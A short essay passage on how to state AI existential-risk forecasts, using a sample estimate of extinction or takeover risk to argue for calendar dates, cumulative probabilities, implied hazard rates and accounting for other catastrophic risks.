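> If nothing else destroys humanity first, there is about a 12% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, from 2027 through 2076. A takeover counts even if people survive it. This assumes that governments and companies work on safety about as hard as they do now. The chance is 1% by the end of 2030 and 8% by the end of 2040. After 2076, the risk from AI is about 0.1% a year. The risk from all other causes of existential catastrophe combined is about 0.05% a year. Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of three.

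Calendar dates are better than relative periods such as "within 50 years", because people still quote estimates long after they are published. A reader in 2030 who came across Hubinger's "within a decade" might think it ran until 2040.

Few people would want to draw a hazard curve, but they can give cumulative probabilities for three dates, which are enough to construct a rough one. In the example, these probabilities imply a hazard of about 0.25% a year until 2030, 0.7% a year in the following decade and 0.1% a year after that. A government can see from the peak in the 2030s when safeguards have to be ready, and from the low rate afterwards that the forecaster doesn't expect the danger to end. A forecaster who expects the risk to be concentrated in a transition could instead give the chance that the transition happens by each date, the risk if it does, and the yearly risk afterwards.

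The other risks affect both the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the value of reducing that chance, because something else could destroy civilisation first. At a combined 0.05% a year, they lower the chance only from 12% to 11.9%, but it would fall to 10.3% if they totalled 1% a year.
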